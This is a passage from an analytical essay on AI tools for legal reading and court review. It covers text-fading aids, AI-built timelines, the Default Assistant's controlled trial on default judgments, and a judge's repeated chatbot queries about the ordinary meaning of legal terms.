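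Gu and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on other kinds of text, including legal documents. The instruction "Delete what adds little to the meaning" is sensible for an exam passage, which argues for a main point. It is risky for an insurance policy, because each rule in it may matter on its own.

The rule about grammar may also make omissions harder to notice. In the homeowner's policy, the black words form a grammatical sentence, so a reader who stops at "30 days" doesn't sense that anything is missing. When participants compared the method with a version that ignored grammar, 15 of the 18 saw a difference, and all 15 preferred the grammatical one. One liked being able to skip the grey words completely, because in the other version readers had to look at some of them. Skipping them is convenient in an exam passage, but having to look might be better when the grey words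 contain an exception in a contract.

One participant complained that the tool had greyed out words that connect one point to the next. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that readers can notice choices they disagree with. But the complaint shows only that one reader noticed one kind of choice, and Gu and colleagues didn't count how many doubtful choices the other participants missed.

### What 22 legal professionals thought of it

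For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed the fading tool to 22 legal professionals and asked how it would fit their work. The group included practising lawyers, in-house counsel and law teachers, and averaged 16.5 years in the profession. None was a sitting judge, although one was a candidate for judicial office.

Fifteen of the 22 said they often or very often skim long documents. Many skim first and then return to the key sections. Some search for a term and read the text around it. Others rely on knowing how a type of document is organized, and one lawyer knew how far to scroll to reach the indemnification clause in a contract. Among people who use AI summaries, some read the summary first to get an overview, while others read the document first and then use the summary to check their understanding. Reading the document first is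 slower, but the reader can then compare the summary with what they read.

Most of all, participants feared missing small details, such as "at least", the difference between "must" and "may", cross-references and even commas. One would not use the fading tool for a first reading. Another called it "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word, yet preferred AI-generated summaries, which leave out nearly all of the words. This participant seems to have wanted a summary for its interpretation, much like talking a document over with a colleague, rather than as a way of reading the text.

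Of the 14 who compared the two approaches, ten preferred faded text and four preferred summaries. Those who preferred faded text liked having the context at hand, and one said the problem with AI summaries was not knowing what they had left out. But another participant could not ignore the grey words and kept trying to read everything. That person would probably save no time, but would be less likely to miss an exception.

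The ten-to-four split reflects opinions about a demonstration, so it doesn't show that lawyers would read faster or miss less. The sample texts were research papers on human-computer interaction, not contracts or court files, and after the first session the participants watched the tool without using it themselves. Gu and Glassman had also helped to design the tool, which may have made some people polite about it.

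The participants' requests are more useful. They wanted the tool inside programs they already use, such as Word, with an explanation of why it fades particular words. They wanted to choose what it emphasises, for instance only the clauses open to negotiation, or the facts separately from the law. Several also wanted a switch to hide the grey text. Gu and colleagues had dropped a slider that did this from an earlier version, partly because readers can't notice a mistake in text they can't see. With the switch on, the homeowner's exception disappears just as it does in the summary. If a court still wanted to offer the switch, it could at least have the hidden text reappear whenever the reader opens a new document.

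Another request was for a display that shows only the differences between documents built from the same template. In the Stuttgart diesel appeals, this could show the judge a paragraph that appears in only one appeal, even if it concerns a fact that isn't among OLGA's criteria. It would also show many harmless differences in wording, which the judge would have to read too.

### Timelines

An AI tool gives Judge Rodriguez a chronology instantly, but someone still has to check that it found each date, matched it to the right event and chose the right events to list. A letter dated 2 June may describe a phone call "last Friday". A contract may have separate dates for signing, taking effect and renewal. One participant in the interviews by Swoopes and colleagues praised AI for summarising and comparing large sets of documents but distrusted its answers when a document mixes several terms and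 dates.

A timeline also tends to miss things that didn't happen. If the homeowner's insurer never answered her first letter, no document records its silence and there is no date to extract, yet the silence may matter to the case. A timeline can also hide disputes about dates. If the homeowner says she first called on 16 May and the insurer says 20 May, a timeline that lists only 16 May presents her account as fact, and the judge can't see from it that the date is disputed.

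An omission can be easier to spot in a timeline than in a summary. The homeowner's timeline has nothing between 3 March and 16 May, and a careful judge might ask what she was doing for those 74 days, which would lead to the plumber's letter. But if she and the insurer had exchanged a dozen routine emails about her premium in April, the timeline would have no obvious gap and the judge might not think to ask.

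A link from each entry to its source page would help the judge catch a wrong date but not a missing event. The tool could therefore add two lists below the timeline. One would contain every dated passage it found but left out, and the other would contain passages that place an event in time without giving a date, such as "the weekend before she called". The tool could still miss some passages altogether, and in a large file the lists might run to many pages. In the homeowner's case, the second list would probably be short and would include the passage about the wardrobe. Where the parties disagree about a date, the timeline should have an entry for each version and name the person who gave it.

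## Recommendations that cite the case file

A judge given a timeline with a link beside each date must still work out what the dates mean. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court, goes further and proposes a finding for each legal requirement in a debt-collection case. Its designers have also tested it in a controlled trial, while nobody has published a controlled trial of OLGA.

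### What a four-minute check misses

The plaintiffs in these cases are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and sue to collect them. Under the statute, a debt buyer must submit business records backed by a sworn declaration (Justia, *2020 California Code*, 2020). If the debt buyer has not complied with the rules, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

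To see how well the staff's four-minute check enforces this, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had already granted. The court should not have granted 4% of them at all, for instance because the debt buyer had sued too late or left out essential evidence. In 10%, the judgment should have been smaller, because the amounts in the request and the complaint didn't match. In 32%, the debt buyer should have had to correct its paperwork first.

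Four percent of 188 is seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. If that range holds for all 30,000 requests a year, it means 600 to 2,400 judgments that the law forbids. The 10% figure is less certain, because an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), covered 100 judgments and found 4% in the same category.

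The court very rarely refuses a request for default judgment. About half of the audited cases entered the sample because the plaintiff had requested one, regardless of the outcome. The court granted all of these requests except two, which it turned away for administrative errors. Six of the requests it granted had defects that should have barred judgment. Other courts may well do worse. The Rhode Center, the Stanford research centre that helped build the tool, calls Los Angeles a national leader for having staff check these requests at all.

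### From a scanned file to a recommendation

The Default Assistant checks seven requirements. "Charge-off" is the point at which the original lender writes the debt off as a loss.

| Requirement | What the reviewer has to confirm |
|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | The complaint gives the date of the last payment, sworn evidence supports it, and the debt buyer sued within four years of it |
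| Balance at charge-off | The complaint gives the balance, and sworn evidence supports it |
| Debtor's address | The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and sworn evidence supports the address |
| Chain of title | The complaint lists everyone who bought the debt after charge-off, and sworn evidence supports the list |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract or account statement shows that the debtor took on the debt |
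| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury |
| Amount requested | The request doesn't exceed what the complaint asked for |

The tool splits these into smaller yes-or-no questions, called sub-requirements. It then works through the file like this:

1. Software turns the scanned pages into text, keeps the tables and headings intact, and stores each page separately.
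2. For each sub-requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages whose meaning is closest to the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables from those pages that bear on the question.
4. The software looks for each quote in the original file. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the others with the exact wording in the file.
5. The model receives the surviving passages and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.
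6. The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotes together, can open the original page with the passage highlighted, and decides.

If the tool finds too little evidence for a requirement, it flags the requirement for the reviewer.

The tool collects the evidence before it writes the explanation because a model that answers first can then pick a quote that seems to fit. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which finding the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims. The fourth step ensures that every quote on the screen is in the file, so this tool can't invent a source the way a chatbot can invent a case. But that step doesn't check whether the quote answers the question or whether another page contradicts it.

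For example, a debt buyer sues in March 2026. The complaint (page 2) and the declaration both give June 2022 as the date of the last payment, which would mean the debt buyer sued in time. But an account statement on page 31 shows that the last payment was in January 2022, so the suit is two months late and the court has to refuse the judgment. If the search in step 2 doesn't retrieve page 31, the tool will recommend "Satisfied" and cite the complaint and the declaration, and a reviewer who opens both cited passages will find nothing wrong.

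### Seven checks joined by AND

A request is valid only if it meets every requirement, so small error rates compound, as they do with the facts that OLGA extracts. If a reviewer gets each of the seven checks right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all seven will be right in only about 70% of files (0.95⁷).

In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because a badly scanned file can cause errors in several checks at once. When mistakes cluster in a few files, more of the other files have none. However the mistakes are distributed, the share of files with all seven answers correct must be between 65% and 95%.

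The reviewer's mistakes mostly harm valid requests. A valid request gets through only if the reviewer gets all seven checks right, so this reviewer would wrongly stop 30% of them. A request with one defect gets through only if the reviewer misses that defect and makes no mistake on the other six checks, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.95⁶, or just under 4%. Wrongly stopped requests also take up court time. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, by the California judge Karin Schwartz (2026), describes courts reviewing the same default package a second and sometimes a third time.

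### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues invited 66 law students to a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, designed with a research attorney from the court who specialises in default judgments. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant and put the two groups in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the same checklist and case files. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the website marked anything unanswered when time ran out as satisfied. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group.

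With the tool, students' accuracy on the average requirement rose from about 88% to about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. They also needed 25.9% less time, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case.

The published rates are precise enough to calculate the number of mistakes of each type. In the table, a missed defect is a requirement the student wrongly accepted, and a false alarm is one the student wrongly rejected. The arrows go from students without the tool to students with it.

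| Requirement | Accuracy | Tool alone | Missed defects | False alarms | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% → 88% | 87% | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
| Balance at charge-off | 86% → 95% | 94% | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% → 92% | 89% | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Chain of title | 88% → 93% | 92% | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% → 98% | 96% | 0 → 0 | 10 → 4 | 7% |
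| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | 98% | 0 → 0 | 7 → 3 | 30% |
| Amount requested | 90% → 91% | 93% | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 | 24% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for all except chain of title and agreement to the debt. The tool saved the most time when a student would otherwise have had to search many pages for a single fact. It helped less when the document was in a predictable place or the reviewer still had to reason about what the documents proved.

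Across all seven requirements, mistakes fell from 167 to 91 out of 1,428 decisions. Of the 76 mistakes avoided, 68 were false alarms. The tool therefore mostly stopped students from rejecting valid claims. That helps debt buyers and spares the court a second review, but it doesn't help a debtor whose case has a real defect.

Debtors gained most on the last requirement, although accuracy rose least there. Students without the tool missed seven of 18 requests for too much money, and students with it missed one. Students with the tool also raised five more false alarms, which offset most of the gain in accuracy. Of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment completely, students without the tool caught eight and students with it caught nine.

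With counts this small, the difference between the groups can easily reverse. In the earlier version of the analysis, which used 217 reviews per group, students with the tool caught one fewer defect in the charge-off balance than students without it. In the later version, they caught one more.

### How often the students accepted bad advice

Worledge and colleagues report that students with the tool caught most of its mistakes. For most requirements, they also found a few cases where students relied too much on the tool.

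The students must also have under-relied on the tool a good deal. The tool alone made about 106 mistakes in the same 1,428 decisions. If the students corrected more than half of them, they accepted at most 52. But they made 91 mistakes in total, so at least 39 must have come from overruling correct recommendations. A court might not notice this problem, because a clerk who rejects the tool's advice looks careful.

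As a result, the student and the tool together were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone, a difference Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. On the amount requested, the tool did better without the student. This is a problem for anyone who defends human review only on grounds of accuracy. However, the answer key covers only the seven requirements, so a clerk who notices other problems in a file gets no credit for them in the trial.

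### Changing the debtor's name

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently by race or gender. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with names that Americans commonly associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. The tool processed each case eight times, once for each combination of race and gender. The largest average difference in accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points, between women and men, and the test could rule out differences of more than two points.

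This is reassuring about names, but the researchers say they have not tested other clues in a file, such as an address in a particular neighbourhood. The tool could also be equally accurate for two groups but miss defects in one group's cases and raise false alarms in the other's, in which case only the first group would lose money. The test covered only the tool's recommendations, not what the students did with them.

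### Students with ten minutes, staff with four

The students had up to ten minutes per case. Those without the tool took nearly six minutes, or about 49 seconds per requirement. Those with it took a little over four minutes, which is close to the pace of court staff. But the students chose their own pace and did not face a backlog of 30,000 files.

Worledge and colleagues consider their test conservative. The students without the tool had more time than court staff and worked from an explicit checklist, which is not standard at the court and may improve accuracy by itself. They also rejected far more requests than the court does. Someone who works faster and without a checklist probably misses more defects, so the tool would help them more.

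That is plausible for missed defects, but most of the measured gain was in false alarms. Staff who almost never reject a request can't have many false alarms, so the 5.3-point gain may not carry over to the court, even if the tool is useful there for another reason.

Experience could also reduce the benefit, since a research attorney who has seen hundreds of files from the same debt buyer may already know where it puts the date of the last payment. The time saving is just as uncertain, because staff may always use the full four minutes, with or without the tool. In that case, any benefit would have to come from better decisions.

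The trial also doesn't show how people will treat the tool after months of use. The students had just finished their training and knew they were in an experiment. A clerk who has opened 500 cited pages and found every one correct may stop opening them. The trial shows that people can use citations to correct the tool when they have enough time, but busy staff may not do so.

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court. In August 2026, Stanford announced a grant to pilot and evaluate the Default Assistant and two other tools there (*AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, 2026). Grants of this type last up to three years. For the results to be convincing, the court would need to assign requests at random to staff with and without the tool, and independent reviewers would need to label a sample from each group. It would help if some of those reviewers had no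 part in building the tool.

### Why a quote may work better than a reason

The Default Assistant could instead have given a rationale, an account of why the answer should be right, such as "The claim appears timely because the plaintiff's records are consistent and complete." This sounds sensible, but the reader can't check it without redoing the work.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. The paper uses a maze as an example. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, it has done the slow work of searching, and the user can quickly check whether the line runs through a wall.

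Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier tests of AI explanations, looking for cases in which a person with an AI did better than either alone. All five tests with explanations that the user could verify met that standard. Of the other 24 tests, 21 did not. The other three did, but people in them did just as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, after the results were known, so their review is a weak test of the theory, though still a good argument for it.

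*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to a direct test. The researchers gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

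| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed so often with Theta's wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, which is what a court would want.

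The Default Assistant gives both an explanation and sources, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment that combination barely reduced agreement with wrong answers. One reason may be that 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The Default Assistant prints the quoted sentence on the screen, so a reviewer sees at least part of the evidence without clicking.

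A court could also leave out the explanation and show only the recommendation and the quote. Whether that helps depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right 93% of the time, the percentages in the table would give about 76% correct answers when people see both the explanation and the sources, and 71% when they see only the sources, because explanations persuade people to accept good advice as well as bad. Those numbers come from lay people answering trivia, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how large it would be in a court.

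Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with Theta's wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations that work out at about half. This finding suggests a more promising change. For the debt with two payment dates, the tool could search the whole file for every date of last payment and print June 2022 and January 2022 side by side, so that the reviewer would see the conflict without having to suspect it.

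### What a citation can't verify

Fok and Weld's standard example of a checkable answer is Albert Einstein's birthplace, which a user can check against a highlighted sentence naming Ulm in a trusted source. In a default case, however, the plaintiff supplied every document. A citation to page 2 confirms that the debt buyer gave June 2022 as the date of the last payment, but not that the debtor paid then. Because the defendant is not in court, nobody is likely to dispute the date.

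An opinion on the California Courts website describes a lawsuit by a woman named Young against the debt buyer Midland Funding. She alleged that Midland had falsely claimed to have served her with its earlier lawsuit, then used that claim to get a default judgment. This is only her allegation, but none of the checklist's seven requirements would test whether she was served, so a file could pass every check, with accurate citations, even if the defendant did not know the case existed.

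Citations are also much better at supporting "Satisfied" than "Not Satisfied". Fok and Weld point out that even the maze has this problem, because a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. A reviewer can open a cited page and confirm in seconds that a sworn declaration is in the file. If the tool flags the declaration as missing, there is no page to open, and the reviewer has to search the file. The defects that matter most to a debtor are often missing documents.

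The tool could shorten this search by listing the pages it retrieved and the passages it considered and rejected. The reviewer could then start with the rest of the file. Schwartz similarly wants the court to be able to see what any court tool reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it flagged or failed to flag an issue.

### How much time is left after checking

Vendors tend to compare the time a task takes by hand with the time the software takes. A court needs to subtract what its staff still have to do, and the time it spends looking after the tool. For one requirement:

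**Net time saved = U − (R + V + e × C) − F/N**

*U* is the time the check takes without the tool. *R* is the time spent reading the recommendation, and *V* is the average time spent verifying it. *e* is the share of recommendations in which the reviewer finds a mistake, and *C* is the time it takes to correct each of those recommendations. *F* is the time the court spends each year maintaining and auditing the tool, and *N* is the number of checks the court makes that year.

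In the trial, *U* was about 49 seconds. The next few values are invented. Reading takes 8 seconds. Verifying a "Satisfied" takes 20 seconds, but verifying a flag for missing evidence takes the full 49 because the reviewer has to search the file. If 15% of recommendations are flags, *V* is about 24 seconds. If 7% of recommendations are wrong and each takes a minute to correct, correction adds an average of 4 seconds. The reviewer then saves roughly 12 seconds per recommendation.

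Upkeep reduces this saving. Repeating the audit of 188 files once a year, with three people spending 14 minutes on each file, would take about 130 hours. For a court with 30,000 requests and seven checks per request, that adds 2 seconds per check and leaves a saving of about 10 seconds. For a court with 3,000 requests, the same audit would add 23 seconds per check, so using the tool would lose the court 10 seconds per check. Small courts may therefore need to share a tool and its audits.

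Staff who spend four minutes on a file have about 34 seconds per requirement. With *U* at 34 and the other values much the same, the tool saves almost no time, even before upkeep is counted. Carefully checking every recommendation would take about as long as the quick check staff do now. The tool could still be worth using if careful checking catches more defects, but the court shouldn't expect to finish earlier.

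The saving is largest when nobody verifies anything. In the example it jumps from 12 seconds to 41, because the reviewer only reads the recommendation and moves on. A court that sees its staff become dramatically faster after a few months should find out whether they still open the cited pages. (The 12.8 seconds in the trial already allow for reading, checking and correcting, because the clock kept running while the students did all three. Only upkeep, and any repeat review of requests sent back by mistake, remain to be subtracted.)

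### When the rules change

Crootof (2019) warned in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that turning legal rules into software makes them harder to change. A judge who decides to read a requirement more strictly can start with the next case. But if the requirement is also built into a tool, someone has to rewrite the instructions, label cases under the new reading and test the tool again. Until then, the staff's main tool still applies the old reading.

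The Default Assistant follows the Los Angeles court's requirements as of September 2025, but these could soon change. Worledge and colleagues report that several judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, second-hand evidence such as one company's account of another company's records. New legislation can also change what a tool needs to check. In 2021, California added separate proof rules for default judgments on private student loans, which appear in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code* (2026). A tool built around debt buyers' general obligations would need new questions for those cases.

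Worledge and colleagues designed the tool so that the court can add, edit or remove one requirement with little effect on the others. They still call lock-in an open problem, because even small changes require money and skilled people. They also argue that the tool could have the opposite effect and make a stricter hearsay rule practical, by freeing up the staff time the rule would require. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the court has someone on staff who can change the tool.

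Schwartz prefers court-wide tools to having each judge invent a private method with a chatbot, but she acknowledges that an error built into a shared tool will recur far more consistently than one judge's error. If the tool misreads the payment table on one debt buyer's standard form, it may misread it in every file from that company. Ten research attorneys working by hand would make different mistakes, and one of them might spot the problem and tell the others. The court can check for such errors by grouping its audit results by plaintiff, since an average across all debt buyers could hide a form that the tool always gets wrong.

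## Asking a model about the law: one chat answer or many

A judge who asks a language model what a word in a contract means may get a different answer by asking again. The judge also has no cited page to check, as a clerk does when doubting the Default Assistant's date of last payment. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the American South, documented two attempts of this kind in unusual detail, publishing his questions and the models' answers in two opinions in 2024.

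### "Landscaping" in Snell

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. A lawsuit alleged that a child got hurt on the cap, and Snell wanted his insurer to defend him. The insurer's duty to do so seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", a word his policy used but didn't define. The trial judge compared dictionary definitions and decided that it wasn't. The Eleventh Circuit also ruled against Snell in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), but for a different reason. Snell had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment when he applied for the insurance, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

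Newsom had already spent hours on the word, as he describes in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result). The dictionaries didn't give him a clear test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from a house, which he had once done and thought of as landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why.

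Half as a joke, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. The next question was "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?", and ChatGPT answered that it can be. He then put both questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard answered the second by saying that it depends on the definition and that there is "no right or wrong answer".

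The opinion prints these four answers, one per question from each model, but not the dates of the queries or the version of ChatGPT. Newsom concluded from them that Snell's work "just might be landscaping", a phrase vague enough to fit both ChatGPT's yes and Bard's refusal to take a side. His first reaction to the photographs had been closer to no. The outcome of the case didn't depend on the meaning of "landscaping", so nobody can tell whether the answers would have changed his vote.

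By the time he wrote the concurrence, Newsom thought the first question was better. It uses the model like a dictionary. To answer the second, the model has to apply the meaning to the facts, which comes close to asking it who should win.

### Thirty answers in Deleon

Joseph Deleon robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to calculate sentences, treat a robbery as more serious if any person "was physically restrained". In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the same appeals court that its earlier decisions required it to count Deleon's conduct as physical restraint.

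Rosenbaum and Newsom each wrote separately to argue that those decisions were wrong. Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" and put the definitions together. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but noted that it fails for phrases like "white noise". He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined "physically restrained" as a whole, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude, Anthropic's model.

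Claude's answer matched ChatGPT's. When Newsom repeated the question in the same chat, Claude gave a shorter answer with fewer examples. This unsettled him, because a printed dictionary doesn't change between two readings. He therefore asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each, in a new chat every time.

The answers varied because chat products choose words partly at random. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word. Newsom couldn't find the temperature settings of the free chat products, but he inferred from the variation that they weren't at zero. One of his clerks also ran the question once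 at zero through OpenAI's paid developer site and got much the same definition.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more repeatable but doesn't change the probabilities behind them. If the first word has a 55% chance of being "Yes" and a 45% chance of being "No", a model at temperature zero will print "Yes" almost every time, and the judge won't see how close the two probabilities were.

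According to Newsom, all thirty answers shared a "common core", which was that restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or some object. He compares this to asking people in the street, who would phrase the definition differently but mean much the same. The comparison makes the answers seem more independent than they are, because ten answers from Claude all come from one model rather than from ten separate speakers.

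Newsom calls the differences among the answers minor, but one could matter in another robbery case. At least three of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and others leave it out. Rosenbaum cites a case in which another appeals court upheld a longer sentence for robbers who pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path. A judge in that case who asked Claude only once might have seen either kind of answer.

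### What the chat window leaves out

In their essay on interface design, Nielsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model. The judge does not see what other answers the same question could have produced, or how rewording it might change the answer. To compare models, the judge has to copy text between browser tabs.

The chat's history can also affect the answer without the judge noticing. Newsom realised afterwards that Claude's second answer might have reflected the first exchange, which was still in the conversation. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use a user's past chats, so two judges could ask the same question and get answers shaped by different histories. Later readers may not be able to put the question to the same model, because the company may have replaced it. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three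 months before the *Snell* opinion came out. Newsom mentioned the change but didn't report asking Gemini.

As an alternative, Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate ChainForge, a free, open-source program. The user types one or more versions of a question, selects the models, and chooses how many answers to collect from each. The program sends all the questions at once and displays the answers side by side. It can save the questions, answers and settings in a dated file that someone else can inspect. The user needs an access key from each AI company but doesn't have to write code.

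In March 2025 they used it to repeat Newsom's trampoline question and sorted the answers from "yes" to "no".

| | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's opinion, May 2024 | 1 answer: yes, it can be | 1 answer: depends on the definition |
| Repeat, March 2025 | 8 yes, 2 leaning yes | 10 leaning no |

The most common wording from Gemini 1.5 was that such a trampoline is "generally not considered 'landscaping'". A judge who consulted only Gemini would therefore have found support for the insurer, rather than the support for Snell that GPT-4 would have given.

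This is good evidence that the choice of model matters for this question. It is weaker evidence against the approach Newsom eventually recommended, because the repeat used only the second question, which he had already called the less suitable one. Nielsen and colleagues also agree with other scholars' criticism of the general question. They put it to ChatGPT again in July 2025, but they don't compare different models' answers to it as the table does for the second question. Bard was also a different product from Gemini 1.5, so the change from neutral to leaning no doesn't show that one model contradicted itself.

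Each model's answers were very consistent. A cautious judge who asked GPT-4 ten times would have received ten answers favoring Snell and probably felt reassured. The judge would have found the disagreement only by asking the second model. Repeating a question is therefore no substitute for asking a different model or changing the wording. Neither Newsom nor this rerun changed the wording of the trampoline question.

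Collecting more answers means more reading. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated the *Deleon* question, the thirty answers came to about 1,800 words. They used a method that groups sentences with similar wording and similar positions, and gives each group a colour. All thirty answers contained a sentence from the group that gives the basic definition. Another view prints the repeated words in pale grey so that the differences stand out. This view seems more useful for *Deleon* because it would help a judge notice an item like blocking someone's path, which a search for what the answers share tends to miss.

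Seeing many answers could also do harm. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study led by Swoopes in which consistent but wrong answers made people doubt their own correct beliefs. A judge may find ten identical mistakes more persuasive than one. The essay demonstrates the software without testing it on judges, and Glassman helped develop the colouring method, so the software still needs an independent trial.

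A judge or lawyer could also quote only the answers that support the result they want. Four wordings, three models and ten runs of each combination give 120 answers to choose from. Newsom's reply to a similar worry is that people can shop around among dictionaries too, and that full disclosure limits the problem. Disclosure works better if the judge settles the wordings and models before seeing any answers and then reports every answer.

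### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a judge's question in 70% of runs and "no" in the other 30%. A judge who asks only once sees one of these answers and can't tell from it that the model's answers vary.

If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, three runs will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). In the other 63% of attempts, the judge sees a split, which is at least a warning. But about 22% of the time, at least two of the three answers will be "no", even though "yes" is the model's more frequent answer.

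To estimate the 70% itself, the judge needs more runs. The usual formula for a rough 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of "yes" answers and *n* is the number of runs. With *p* at 0.7, ten runs leave a margin of 28 percentage points either way, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 42% to 98%. A hundred runs cut the margin to 9 points. To halve the margin, the judge has to run the question four times as often.

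The formula doesn't work when all the answers agree, because it gives a margin of zero. A model that outputs "yes" three-quarters of the time will produce ten "yes" answers in about one of every 18 sets of ten (0.75¹⁰ is 5.6%). Ten unanimous answers, like Gemini's on the trampoline, therefore make it unlikely that many more runs would show a large split, but they don't rule out a modest one.

All these figures measure the model's consistency. Suppose a proper survey found that only 35% of Americans would call an in-ground trampoline landscaping. A hundred runs of the model would give an answer near 70%, and a million would give almost exactly 70%, still twice the survey figure. Nielsen and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing precision from accuracy. A badly adjusted scale, for example, is precise but inaccurate if it gives the same wrong weight every time.

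Even the survey wouldn't settle what the law requires. The deciding fact in *Snell* was a statement in the insurance application. Neither of Newsom's questions mentioned the application, so asking them more times wouldn't have brought it up.

### Do judges ask mainly in hard cases?

Newsom turned to ChatGPT when he was stuck. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that other judges will do the same, and so will use models most on the questions where models may be least reliable. They borrow the idea from George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued in 1984 that disputes reaching judgment aren't a random sample of all disputes. When the answer is obvious, the parties usually settle, so a disproportionate share of the cases courts see are close.

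Such a pattern would be worrying because a judge who is unsure of the answer would have trouble spotting a wrong one. If dictionaries and precedent haven't helped, the judge also has little left to check the model against. Nielsen and colleagues therefore object to two proposals by other legal scholars for using models in difficult cases: having a chatbot argue both sides, and using its answer to check the judge's gut feeling. They fear anchoring, in which the first answer a judge sees influences the judge's own.

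They say the hypothesis has not been investigated, but they offer evidence from other fields. In a laboratory study of trip planning, people turned to AI more when they were uncertain. Child-protection workers also relied more on a risk-scoring tool when they were unsure about a family. Neither group was interpreting law, but it would be surprising if judges were completely different.

Newsom's own cases only partly support the idea. *Snell* fits it well, but *Deleon* fits much less well, because he agreed that precedent decided the case and found the dictionary method satisfactory. He writes that he consulted ChatGPT partly because he couldn't help himself.

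Published opinions are also a poor sample for testing the hypothesis. A judge who asks a chatbot about an easy point has no reason to write a concurrence about it. Even if judges used models equally often for easy and hard questions, the uses they discussed would mostly be the hard ones. This is the selection problem Priest and Klein described, and it could make the hypothesis look true when it isn't.

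Nielsen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini may have disagreed about the trampoline because the question was hard. To support that, they would also need to show that the two models agree on easy questions, such as whether planting a hedge is landscaping. They acknowledge some evidence against their suggestion, a finding by Matthew Dahl and colleagues that when a model invents legal material, its confidence doesn't track its chance of being correct. That finding doesn't really contradict them, because a model can make more mistakes on hard questions and still sound equally confident on easy and hard ones.

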